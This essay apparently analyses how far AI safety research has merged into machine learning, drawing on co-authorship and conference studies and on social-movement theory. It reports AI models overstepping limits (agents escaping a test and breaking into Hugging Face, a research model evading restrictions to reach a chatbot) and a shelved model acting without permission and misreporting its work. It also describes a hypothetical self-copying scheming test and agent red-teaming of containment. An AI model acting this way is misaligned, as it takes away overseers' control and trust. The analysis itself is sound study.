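OpenAI has repeatedly closed teams that worked on long-term risks. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, the last of which was closed early in 2026. Jan Leike, who helped found the Superalignment team, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to shiny products.

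A fourth team, Preparedness, assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, but the company denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams handle separate subjects, such as biological risks and cyberattacks. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

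This could be an improvement, because a biologist who works beside the people building a model may notice a problem sooner than a central team would. But dangers that span several subjects may then be no one's responsibility. Constantin makes this objection in an article, saying that no single team now has "the whole picture", although Jain presumably should.

The timing looked bad because, a few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) names OpenAI's safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, among several senior people who had recently left. None of this proves that the company had lost interest in the work. The former head of Preparedness stayed to study AI systems that improve themselves, and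 Jain's staff soon played a central part in a costly decision.

### A pause and a shelved model

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

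Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. An incident detected by the company's own monitoring clearly caused the pause. It's less clear whether OpenAI would have stopped for the same event a year earlier, before the attack on Hugging Face made such escapes a public issue. OpenAI hasn't said how much money it lost, so we can only say that it accepted a short delay.

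In the other decision, also in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In tests, the safety team found that the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools unsafely and misreported what it had done. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

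Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. That is useful to a customer, but a model that keeps trying may also keep going when it should have stopped to ask. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

This is the best evidence here that embedded safety staff can affect a release. They ran the tests, and their head cited the results when explaining the decision. But the public record doesn't show who decided, whether Jain could have blocked the release alone, or whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. Incidents and outside pressure may have mattered just as much. OpenAI had halted training days before, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower development earlier that month.

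The faults were also ones that customers would have noticed. Few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, and a scandal could have hurt the share sale. OpenAI might have shelved the model as ordinary quality control. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that did badly on an evaluation for some hidden danger, because the company would then have to give up sales for little visible benefit.

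### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September, about two weeks before OpenAI shelved the model, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements the company signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which show how much control OpenAI keeps. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its findings. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI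 declined to confirm something.

As written, these terms are better than those the anonymous former employee described for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share from a pilot review.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced OpenAI to act. California had sued the company that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also supported its commitments under an agreement with the White House. The lawsuit can't have started the programme, because Altman had made his pledge two months earlier, but it gave OpenAI another reason to follow through.

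The pilot had already shown why outsiders are useful. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

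### When AI agents do the safety work

During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its own defences. The agents tried to break out of restricted environments. They found software flaws unknown to the company and mistakes in how it had set up its services, some of which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI fixed the problems it found before training resumed, and said that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors.

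Agents are well suited to testing containment because success is easy to check. A company can run thousands of attempts, record whether the agent reached the internet, and have people examine the few that succeeded. Research on whether a model has hidden aims is much harder to automate because there is no agreed way to check the answer. An agent built on a similar model might also have the fault it is looking for. If companies automate whatever they can check, they may produce many results on containment while making slow progress on problems that are harder to measure.

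Automation could also weaken the researchers' position. Korbak et al. report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Managers have some reason to listen to employees they need and competitors would gladly hire. They would have less reason if AI agents could do most of those employees' work.

In cognitive science, psychologists filled the shared journal because they outnumbered everyone else. AI companies could outnumber researchers at non-profits far more quickly by running more copies of their models. Outside researchers would then need a lot of computing power to check the results, and they might have to ask the same companies for it.

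## How far AI safety has merged with machine learning

Safety researchers at companies, universities and non-profits publish at the same conferences as other machine-learning researchers, which is one sign of a merger. In cognitive science, different indicators showed different kinds of absorption, so for AI safety it helps to look separately at who works with whom, what the conferences accept, who trains and pays researchers, and what the field still runs for itself. The answers can differ even for one researcher, who may publish only at machine-learning conferences but depend entirely on a philanthropist's grants.

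### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship shows whether people from two fields work together, which they may not do even if they attend the same conferences. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used it to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, though the 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), were not yet available.

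Roytburg and Miller searched these papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". Many of the matches were false, so they used a language model to select the papers that were mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. They report that 83.1% of the links were within safety or within ethics.

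This figure means little unless we know what share of collaborations would fall within a group by chance. If 90 safety researchers and 10 ethics researchers chose co-authors at random, the chance that both members of a pair worked on safety would be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both worked on ethics would be about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. About 82% of collaborations would therefore be within a group. With 50 people in each group, the share would be only about 50%.

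Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within a group, either safety or ethics, and shuffling the authors' labels 1,000 times showed that this was well above chance. They don't report the chance figure, but their other results allow an estimate. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with one another, and ethics authors had 68.2%, so for every link between the groups there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics. Safety authors therefore had about 55% of all link ends and ethics authors 45%, and chance would put 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%, of links within a group. The observed 83% is much higher, so the separation looks real.

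These numbers produce 83.1% only if the network contains just two groups, but 2,328 of the 4,564 linked authors (51%) matched both kinds of terms. The calculation seems either to leave these people out or to assign each to one side. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% describes only the authors who stayed entirely within one subject, and the divide is narrower than that figure makes it sound.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two communities depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. (The abstract of the published version attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors.) When they shuffled the labels, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of this concentration is therefore ordinary, since a few prolific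 people connect much of almost any large network.

In another of their measures, chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% they expected by chance. But chains of that length connected only 15.0% of pairs in which both people worked on ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers. This weakens the measure as evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

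These results don't measure how separate AI safety is from machine learning as a whole, because the network contains only safety and ethics papers. A safety researcher could write every paper with colleagues who otherwise study image compression, and the network wouldn't show it. The network also leaves out people who never publish at these conferences, who are probably the most separate. A better test would use all 102,329 papers and check whether safety authors work with other machine-learning researchers more or less often than chance predicts.

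### Safety's share of the conferences

The closest available proxy for the merger is a count of where safety papers appear. For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%.

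Conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1% of the safety papers, and conferences on AI ethics published the rest. That split is close to what chance would produce, because the machine-learning and language conferences supplied about 97.5% of all the papers in the sample. Only 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at those conferences. By this measure, safety has merged with machine learning much more completely than ethics has.

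Other counting methods give different shares. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from the main machine-learning and language conferences and found that safety's share rose from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Their definition of safety includes factual errors and hate speech, which many researchers were already studying in 2022. Silva and Oduro found only 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined, so in their data the share at least quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, compared with growth of a third in the keyword count.

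Some of this growth may simply be due to the rise of chatbot research at the conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, rose from about 15% of the total to about 50%. Safety research has grown quickly, but more slowly than generative AI research. There were roughly two safety papers for every three on generative AI in 2022, and about two for every nine by 2025.

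The estimates also depend on how broadly safety is defined. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety and agreed with that classification for only 27.3% of them. They put 31.0% under reliability, a category that includes the robustness of image classifiers, and 32.1% under general machine learning. But they count as safety any interpretability research that yields general insight into how models work, even if it studies toy models. Without the group of papers that is mostly interpretability, safety's share in 2025 would fall from 6.4% to about 4.3%.

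A reasonable range for 2025 is therefore 4% to 12%, depending on what counts as safety. A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the fields are separate. Once machine-learning researchers treat a safety problem as ordinary engineering, a strict classifier will stop counting it as safety, much as researchers stop citing the source of an idea once everybody accepts it.

### What the reviewers let through

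The conferences have also taken up some parts of the field much more than others. Three subjects made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 28 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, the control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These subjects are much closer to what the founders feared.

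The figure of 28 is probably an undercount of such work. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main subject, and they excluded workshops and the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where authors may send tests of dangerous capabilities. Companies and non-profits also publish such tests themselves. The conferences have accepted some work on the subject, including a 2024 ICML paper on keeping a model safe even if it is deliberately trying to subvert its overseers. Still, the imbalance fits Whitley's account of tightly organised host disciplines, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automatic scores.

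Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of AI safety, is the abstract study of how goal-directed systems reason. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight. The share fell because hundreds of people working on language models began publishing at the same conferences.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) takes a more welcoming view, describing AI safety as a natural extension of older engineering practice. It maps the words that occur together in peer-reviewed safety papers and finds clusters around familiar machine-learning subjects, such as safe reinforcement learning and training classifiers to withstand unusual data. The description may fit these papers, but they had all passed peer review, so we would expect them to resemble work that reviewers already knew how to judge.

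Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest two reasons why some risks get much more attention than others. The first is that researchers can detect violent text or an illegal image fairly easily, so they can publish results sooner. Slow harms, such as losing a skill by letting a chatbot do the work, take longer to measure. Among about 18,000 papers in 2025, they found just ten on harms to people's thinking and mental health. They also think that academics increasingly follow the companies, which have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They admit that both explanations rest heavily on their own perceptions. But if they are right about the companies, safety researchers who adapt to machine learning are adapting to a discipline whose interests companies already influence.

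AI safety also has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences, but for safety they had to add 1,397 papers from 35 research organisations and various individuals to an earlier collection of 383. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds a conference for both subjects, but Roytburg and Miller complain that its call for papers puts the two in separate tracks.

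A safety researcher who wants formal peer review usually has to satisfy reviewers with wider interests, which favours absorption. Many people in the field publish without formal review instead.

### Students and jobs

Papers can't show who trained their authors or what jobs they take next. The best-known training programme outside universities is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. According to Transformer, applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

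If MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, it now has roughly as many places as it had applicants three years earlier, so the programme must have expanded unless it accepted everyone then. A growing number of applicants shows that people want to enter a field, but not that the field has permanent jobs for them. MATS doesn't award doctorates, so a scholar who wants to become a professor still needs a university department.

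Departments are becoming more willing to take people who work on AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who had criticised newcomers to interpretability for repeating older work, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students. If those students take their doctorates with computer science professors, computer science departments will train the next generation of safety researchers, even though a donor's programme first recruited some of them. Stronger evidence of a merger would be how many departments appoint professors specifically for AI safety, and whether those professors' colleagues count work on catastrophic risks towards tenure.

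Many AI safety researchers don't depend on tenure committees. METR, for example, is a non-profit that tests AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. It has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest known philanthropic funder, and from other organisations linked to effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's centre for testing AI.

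People in this network can change jobs several times without applying to a university. They have something like the protected job market that Stephen Turner thought interdisciplinary fields lacked, except that they qualify for jobs through friends and former colleagues rather than doctorates. Alex Altair, who recruited for a small research group called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring somebody he knew was much easier because he didn't have to vet them. The field therefore depends less on computer science departments and more on the donors and companies that pay for the jobs.

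### Who still pays

Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer. This category is broader than alignment, so how much went to technical research is unclear. MATS and ARENA, another training programme, also rely on a small circle of donors with similar views.

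Government money is harder to compare. The British fund for alignment research is about £15 million, roughly a tenth of Coefficient Giving's total, but this excludes the AI Security Institute's own staff and testing. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, which is one reason non-profits turn to private donors. Ordinary grant agencies taking over these costs would be good evidence of absorption.

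Even complete accounts wouldn't show how much companies spend on AI safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count all, half or none of the engineer's salary as safety spending. Any estimate of companies' share of safety funding would depend on such choices, and companies that want to look responsible have a reason to count generously.

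Donors' money can also attract people who don't share the donors' mission. Shazeda Ahmed, interviewed in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, says that some computer science professors used grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to take a term off from teaching and do research. By her account, they treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the beliefs behind it. If she is right, counting a donor's grants would overstate how many people have joined the donor's cause.

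### A culture outside the conferences

The strongest evidence of separation is that the field runs its own forums for publishing and judging research. Many alignment researchers first publish on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where others may criticise the work within hours. The more selective AI Alignment Forum requires newcomers to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Its moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This is a form of peer review, but the alignment community chooses the reviewers and sets the standards.

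In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to write them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may reasonably think that is too long.

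Machine-learning researchers have also become impatient with peer review, and their discipline has moved some way towards the habits of AI safety as it absorbs the field. They routinely post papers online before peer review, so most people have already read the important ones by the time of a conference. Skipping peer review therefore distinguishes AI safety less sharply than it might have done twenty years ago.

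In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the separation extends beyond publishing habits. They describe an "epistemic community" whose members share values as well as ways of producing knowledge. Its members recruit through forums and career advice, forecast the progress of AI, write research papers and run prize competitions. Conference statistics count only some of the papers and none of the other activities. A student could choose a career because of an online forum, see the work as urgent because of the same community's forecasts, and then publish a conventional paper at NeurIPS.

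Ahmed and her colleagues also found that the community's members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Judged by job titles, this would count as absorption, but Ahmed's team sees it as a way for the community to extend its influence. The same person can be absorbed into an institution and extend the community's influence there. The important question is whether researchers still choose problems because of the original mission after a few years in a university or company job.

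The study describes practices but doesn't measure how many people share them, and it began in 2022, before most of the growth at the conferences. It appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's papers, so fairly sympathetic reviewers assessed its criticism of an insular community. One of the editors told Hendrix that they used this arrangement partly because critical work on AI had been hard to publish elsewhere.

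Some readers also think the description of AI safety as insular is out of date. A commenter on Transformer's article claims that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference and that MATS helps to sponsor NeurIPS. The commenter gives no data for the first claim, but a simple check would be to match the names of former scholars to conference papers.

### Which way the indicators point

| Indicator | Direction | What would test it better |
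|---|---|---|
| Co-authorship | Separation from ethics, with no result for machine learning | Links between safety authors and all other machine-learning authors |
| Where papers appear | Merger | Papers that the conferences rejected or never received |
| Subjects of papers | Merger for some problems, much less for others | Preprints, company reports, workshops and benchmark tracks |
| Training and jobs | Mixed | Doctoral places, faculty posts and the later careers of MATS scholars |
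| Money | Separation, at least among non-profits | Government and company spending, counted by one definition |
| Forums and non-profits | Separation | How much of their work later reaches a conference |

The gap in the first row should be the easiest to fill, because Roytburg and Miller have published their code and most of the conference records are public. If safety authors work with other machine-learning researchers about as often as chance predicts, the forums and donors may be left over from a time when the field was more isolated. If they rarely do, the two groups are separate communities that publish at the same conferences.

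## Whether absorption is success or loss of mission

Counts of shared authors and conferences can show how far a field has merged with its host discipline, but not whether its founders should be pleased. The sociologist William Gamson faced a similar problem with protest groups, because some won official recognition and little else. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945, and asked two questions about each.

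### Acceptance and gains

Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes Gamson's definitions of acceptance and new advantages. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", and it won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath.

Two yes-or-no answers give four outcomes. In the imaginary case of fire-spread studies, they would look like this:

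- Full response (acceptance and gains). Universities give the fire researchers posts, and fewer towns burn.
- Co-optation (acceptance without gains). The researchers get their posts, but towns burn as before.
- Preemption (gains without acceptance). The fire service makes towns safer and ignores the researchers.
- Collapse (neither). The grants end, the researchers leave, and towns burn.

For a research field, acceptance means posts and space in the host discipline's journals, and gain means progress on the problem the field was founded to solve. Someone who calls absorption a success may mean only that the field won acceptance, while someone who calls it a loss of mission usually means co-optation, which is acceptance without gain, so the two can agree on all the facts.

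Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports that researchers who reanalysed his data found that groups also did better if they weren't trying to displace their opponents. This may be true of research fields too. Machine-learning researchers could add robustness to their list of subjects without giving anything up, whereas a demand to stop building more capable models threatens their main work.

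But the sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data and concluded that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect, while national crises mattered a great deal. The data also cover only 53 protest groups, many of them trade unions, so they are a weak basis for predictions about professors.

Later scholars mostly stopped asking simply whether a movement succeeded. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, explain that Gamson's second question works well for a group with one main goal, such as votes for women. But a group with far-reaching goals can fail to achieve its stated programme and still win a lot for the people it represents. Those people may also benefit from changes the group didn't cause. Amenta and colleagues add that the most valuable gains give a group lasting influence, as the right to vote does.

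By this broader standard, AI safety could do a lot of good without solving the problem of controlling very capable machines, for instance if the European code of practice prevents a smaller disaster.

Credit is hard to assign even in cases that look simple. In 1995 Shell gave up its plan for disposing of an old North Sea oil rig soon after Greenpeace called for a boycott, but Giugni points out that someone else, such as a politician, might have persuaded Shell. Professors began to take alignment seriously when language models became useful, so the founders of AI safety can't take all the credit.

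### The five historical fields compared

The table separates what the hosts did with each field's ideas, people, institutions and founding problem.

| Field | Ideas | People | Institutions | Founding problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Several disciplines took different parts | Mostly stayed in their own professions | Most American programmes closed | Dropped |
| Operations research | Universities developed the mathematics | Business schools hired many | Journals and societies survived, but some departments closed | Left mainly to practitioners |
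| Area studies | Departments took some | Departments hired and promoted them by their own standards | Many centres survive on insecure money | Partly served |
| Cognitive science | Psychologists adopted many | Psychologists became the largest group | The society and journal survive | Still pursued, mainly by psychologists |
| Law and economics | Law schools and judges took many | Law schools gave them posts | Centres inside law schools, and an association | Pursued by scholars, with the patron's political aim partly met |

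Several of these entries are debatable. Cybernetics is listed as "dropped" because the Macy Foundation was paying for scientists from different fields to understand one another, and no host discipline took on that aim. The label may seem harsh, because engineers and neuroscientists still study feedback and information.

Operations researchers still give practical advice in companies and the armed forces, so the label "dropped" would be wrong for them, even though the leading American journals published little such work. The label "partly served" is a compromise for area studies, because the centres still teach languages and specialists explain foreign wars to the public, but few comparative researchers aim to inform policy.

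It is generous to describe cognitive science's original aim as "still pursued" if its members are using computational methods less. But the aim in Sloan's report was to find out what the mind can represent and compute, and a psychologist can do that as well as anybody. Law and economics needs two entries because its scholars wanted to predict the effects of legal rules, while the Olin Foundation also wanted those scholars to move in a conservative direction.

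In Gamson's terms, law and economics comes closest to a full response, followed by cognitive science. Operations research in American universities looks like co-optation, and area studies falls somewhere between full response and co-optation. Cybernetics resembles a collapse, but Gamson's scheme has no good category for a group whose ideas flourished after it broke up.

### Bridges that stay up

Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's centre for AI safety, has said that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that stay up as a separate subject from building bridges. Hendrycks and colleagues made the same comparison. If they are right, AI safety will have succeeded when it no longer needs a separate name, because building an unsafe system will count as bad work.

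Civil engineering has specialists in structural reliability, but they work inside the discipline, and other engineers have to meet standards based on their work. This kind of absorption would be attractive for AI safety but demanding, because AI researchers would have to change their idea of good work. Russell has argued for such a change. He wants them to build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore defer to them, instead of machines that pursue a fixed objective.

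The comparison is less helpful about how to get there. Bridge builders care about collapse partly because everyone can see it, clients won't pay for it, and courts may hold the engineer responsible. A hidden fault in an AI system may create none of these pressures, and until someone can detect it, machine-learning researchers have no routine way to count it against the system's builder.

### A review of 383 papers

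The best statistical support for Russell's view comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), in which Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh connect AI safety to the long history of making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They think tying the field to human extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction arguments resist safety measures in general.

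They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This found 2,666 papers, and they added another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383, or about one in seven.

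Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or blurred images. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour". One of the most cited papers in that group is about corrigibility (whether a system will let people correct it or switch it off), and another is about what happens when a system can change its own code.

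The review shows that many people were doing safety research that requires no opinion about extinction. But the smallest group is the one closest to the founders' fears, which suggests that AI safety overlaps least with older engineering concerns on the problems that worried the founders most.

The search may exaggerate this imbalance. The word "robust" is common in statistics, so it would return many papers on noisy data. The review also leaves out the forums where people concerned about extinction usually publish, and its search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers at the main conferences. *AI Safety for Everyone* acknowledges the limits on dates and sources.

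The practical argument for welcoming skeptics doesn't depend on these counts. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly may still invent a better way to monitor AI systems, and a field that requires her to share its beliefs will lose her help. The field can welcome her without letting her set everyone else's priorities.

### What happened with the apes

Isolation can also make research worse. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language.

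The psychologist Herbert Terrace led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and at first he thought Nim was making sentences. When he later studied video recordings of the lessons, he noticed that the teachers had often signed first. Nim had largely been copying them to get what he wanted.

A tester could make a similar mistake with an AI model. Suppose she tells the model to pursue its goal "at any cost" and lets it discover that the company will soon replace it. In 3 of 100 runs, the model tries to copy itself to another computer. She might report that it schemed to survive, but it may only have been following her instruction. To find out, she would have to repeat the test without the words "at any cost".

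The 2025 paper warned that researchers who already expect rogue AI may read too much into such results, particularly when the same few people from a "tight-knit community" write most of the papers. A sceptical colleague from another field would probably ask for the second test straight away.

The critics wanted better experiments because they took the danger seriously. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so nobody needs a contrived test to show that agents can do serious damage without permission. The break-in doesn't by itself show that the agents had secret aims, and researchers still need careful controls to find out whether they did.

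Isolation can also let a few people's tastes determine what the field studies. Transformer reports that Hendrycks called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them.

A defender of separate institutions can answer that a field can get criticism without being absorbed. Machine learning's peer review is in poor shape, and one of its main conferences has had to condemn reviewers who used chatbots to do their reviews. Terrace corrected the project he himself ran because he had kept recordings and was willing to look at them again.

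AI safety researchers could similarly publish their full records, run control tests and pay sceptics to look for mistakes. This is a good answer if they do it. Otherwise, they have to hope that someone like Terrace finds their mistakes.

### Ngo on translating the problem

Richard Ngo thinks people in AI safety tried too hard to win acceptance. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers used different basic concepts from machine-learning researchers, and often wasted time or confused themselves by translating their ideas into machine-learning terms.

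For example, machine-learning researchers used to assume that a designer gives a system its goal as a numerical reward. They had no obvious place for the idea of telling it in English what to do, or for situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in training. Both ideas proved useful for describing language models, and researchers eventually adopted them.

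In other cases, Ngo thinks the translation damaged the idea. One example is "goal misgeneralization", a term for when a system learns the wrong goal from its training. Suppose a program is trained on a game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. It may learn to get the coin or to go right. Both goals fit the training equally well, and the difference appears only when somebody moves the coin.

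The machine-learning term implies that the program generalised incorrectly, but nothing in its training made one goal correct. Ngo thinks the lack of a correct goal is the real problem, and that the term hides it.

He includes his own work in the criticism, saying he now places much less value on a paper he wrote largely to explain alignment in machine learning's terms. He also says that Open Philanthropy pushed hard for engagement with machine learning, which he calls a significant mistake. If he is right, a patron can encourage absorption while still funding a separate field.

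Some of his examples weaken his argument. He concedes that translation seems to have helped research on "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model uses facts from its training that aren't in the question. He also says that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and reminding them of earlier work. Newcomers to interpretability reinvented existing methods, and would have benefited from more of both kinds of help.

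It is hard to say what alignment researchers would have achieved if they had kept to themselves. Ngo thinks people at a distance from the best-funded groups are producing most of the important new concepts, including the idea of understanding a model through the personas it adopts. A reader called leogao replied that the work on personas looked like "unfalsifiable just so stories". Nobody could settle this disagreement until the two agreed on what counts as progress. Machine learning's benchmarks have faults, but they do let people agree on that.

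### Wentworth on choosing easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works outside the companies and universities, made a different complaint in a December 2024 LessWrong essay. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He argued that most people in AI safety now work on problems they can make progress on instead of those that will decide whether humanity survives.

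This could happen even if nobody changed their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 50 new researchers choose a very hard problem and 50 choose an easier one. After three years, 10% of the first group and 60% of the second have results. If funders keep only those with results, 5 remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easier one. The hard problem's share of the researchers has fallen from half to a seventh, and most newcomers will learn from people who chose the easier one.

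The mechanism is plausible, and absorption into an academic discipline would strengthen it, because departments also judge people by results. In operations research, such a preference proved hard to reverse once it was established.

But scientists have good reasons to choose problems they can solve. A researcher who spends ten years on an impossible question hasn't helped anyone, and solving an easier problem sometimes provides the tools for a harder one. Nobody could have studied how large language models represent truth before such models existed. Researchers also disagree about which problems will matter most, so Wentworth's judgement might be wrong.

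This answers the claim that work on easier problems is useless, but not the claim about selection. Funders in the example reward whatever produces results within three years, whether or not it helps with the hard problem. If the easier work is a step towards the hard problem, some of the 30 should eventually move on to the hard problem, and a funder could check whether they do.

### Letting most of the field go and protecting the rest

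A compromise between the two arguments would let machine learning absorb most of AI safety, including robustness, preference learning and much of interpretability, while a smaller group worked on problems that conferences and companies had little reason to reward. The founders would still have some people working on their original problem, and everyone else could benefit from the larger field's money and criticism.

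The group would first need money that didn't depend on quick results. If it had 50 researchers who cost $300,000 each per year, including computing and administration, it would need $15 million a year. A donor would have to endow it with $375 million to provide this indefinitely, assuming it spent 4% of the endowment each year. That is nearly twice what Coefficient Giving has granted for work on very powerful AI since January 2024. A very rich donor could therefore afford the group, but ordinary grants of two or three years wouldn't protect it.

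A core of AI safety researchers would also have to choose its own members. If they all hoped to become computer science professors, they would be as vulnerable as the area specialists were.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how fragile such a group can be even when it does its own hiring. The institute supported theoretical work on agent foundations for many years but no longer has a team for it. Ngo thinks the former members still do excellent work, despite strong scepticism from the part of AI safety that has most of the money and jobs.

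The group would also need access to the most capable models for any work beyond theory. Only companies can grant that access, and they can withdraw it. A legal right of access would protect the researchers better than an invitation, though companies would reasonably want to keep their trade secrets.

A group with secure funding, control over its own hiring and special access could easily repeat the mistakes of the ape researchers. It should therefore pay outsiders to look for flaws in its work and publish what they find. Its members should also spend time in companies or universities, partly so that their ideas reach people who build AI systems.

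These safeguards conflict with one another. People who move often may adopt the host's priorities, and outside critics may recommend closing a line of research that needs more time. A patron would have to decide in advance how much failure it was willing to fund. If it replaced the group after five years without a breakthrough, it would be selecting people in the way Wentworth describes.

### Was there one mission to lose?

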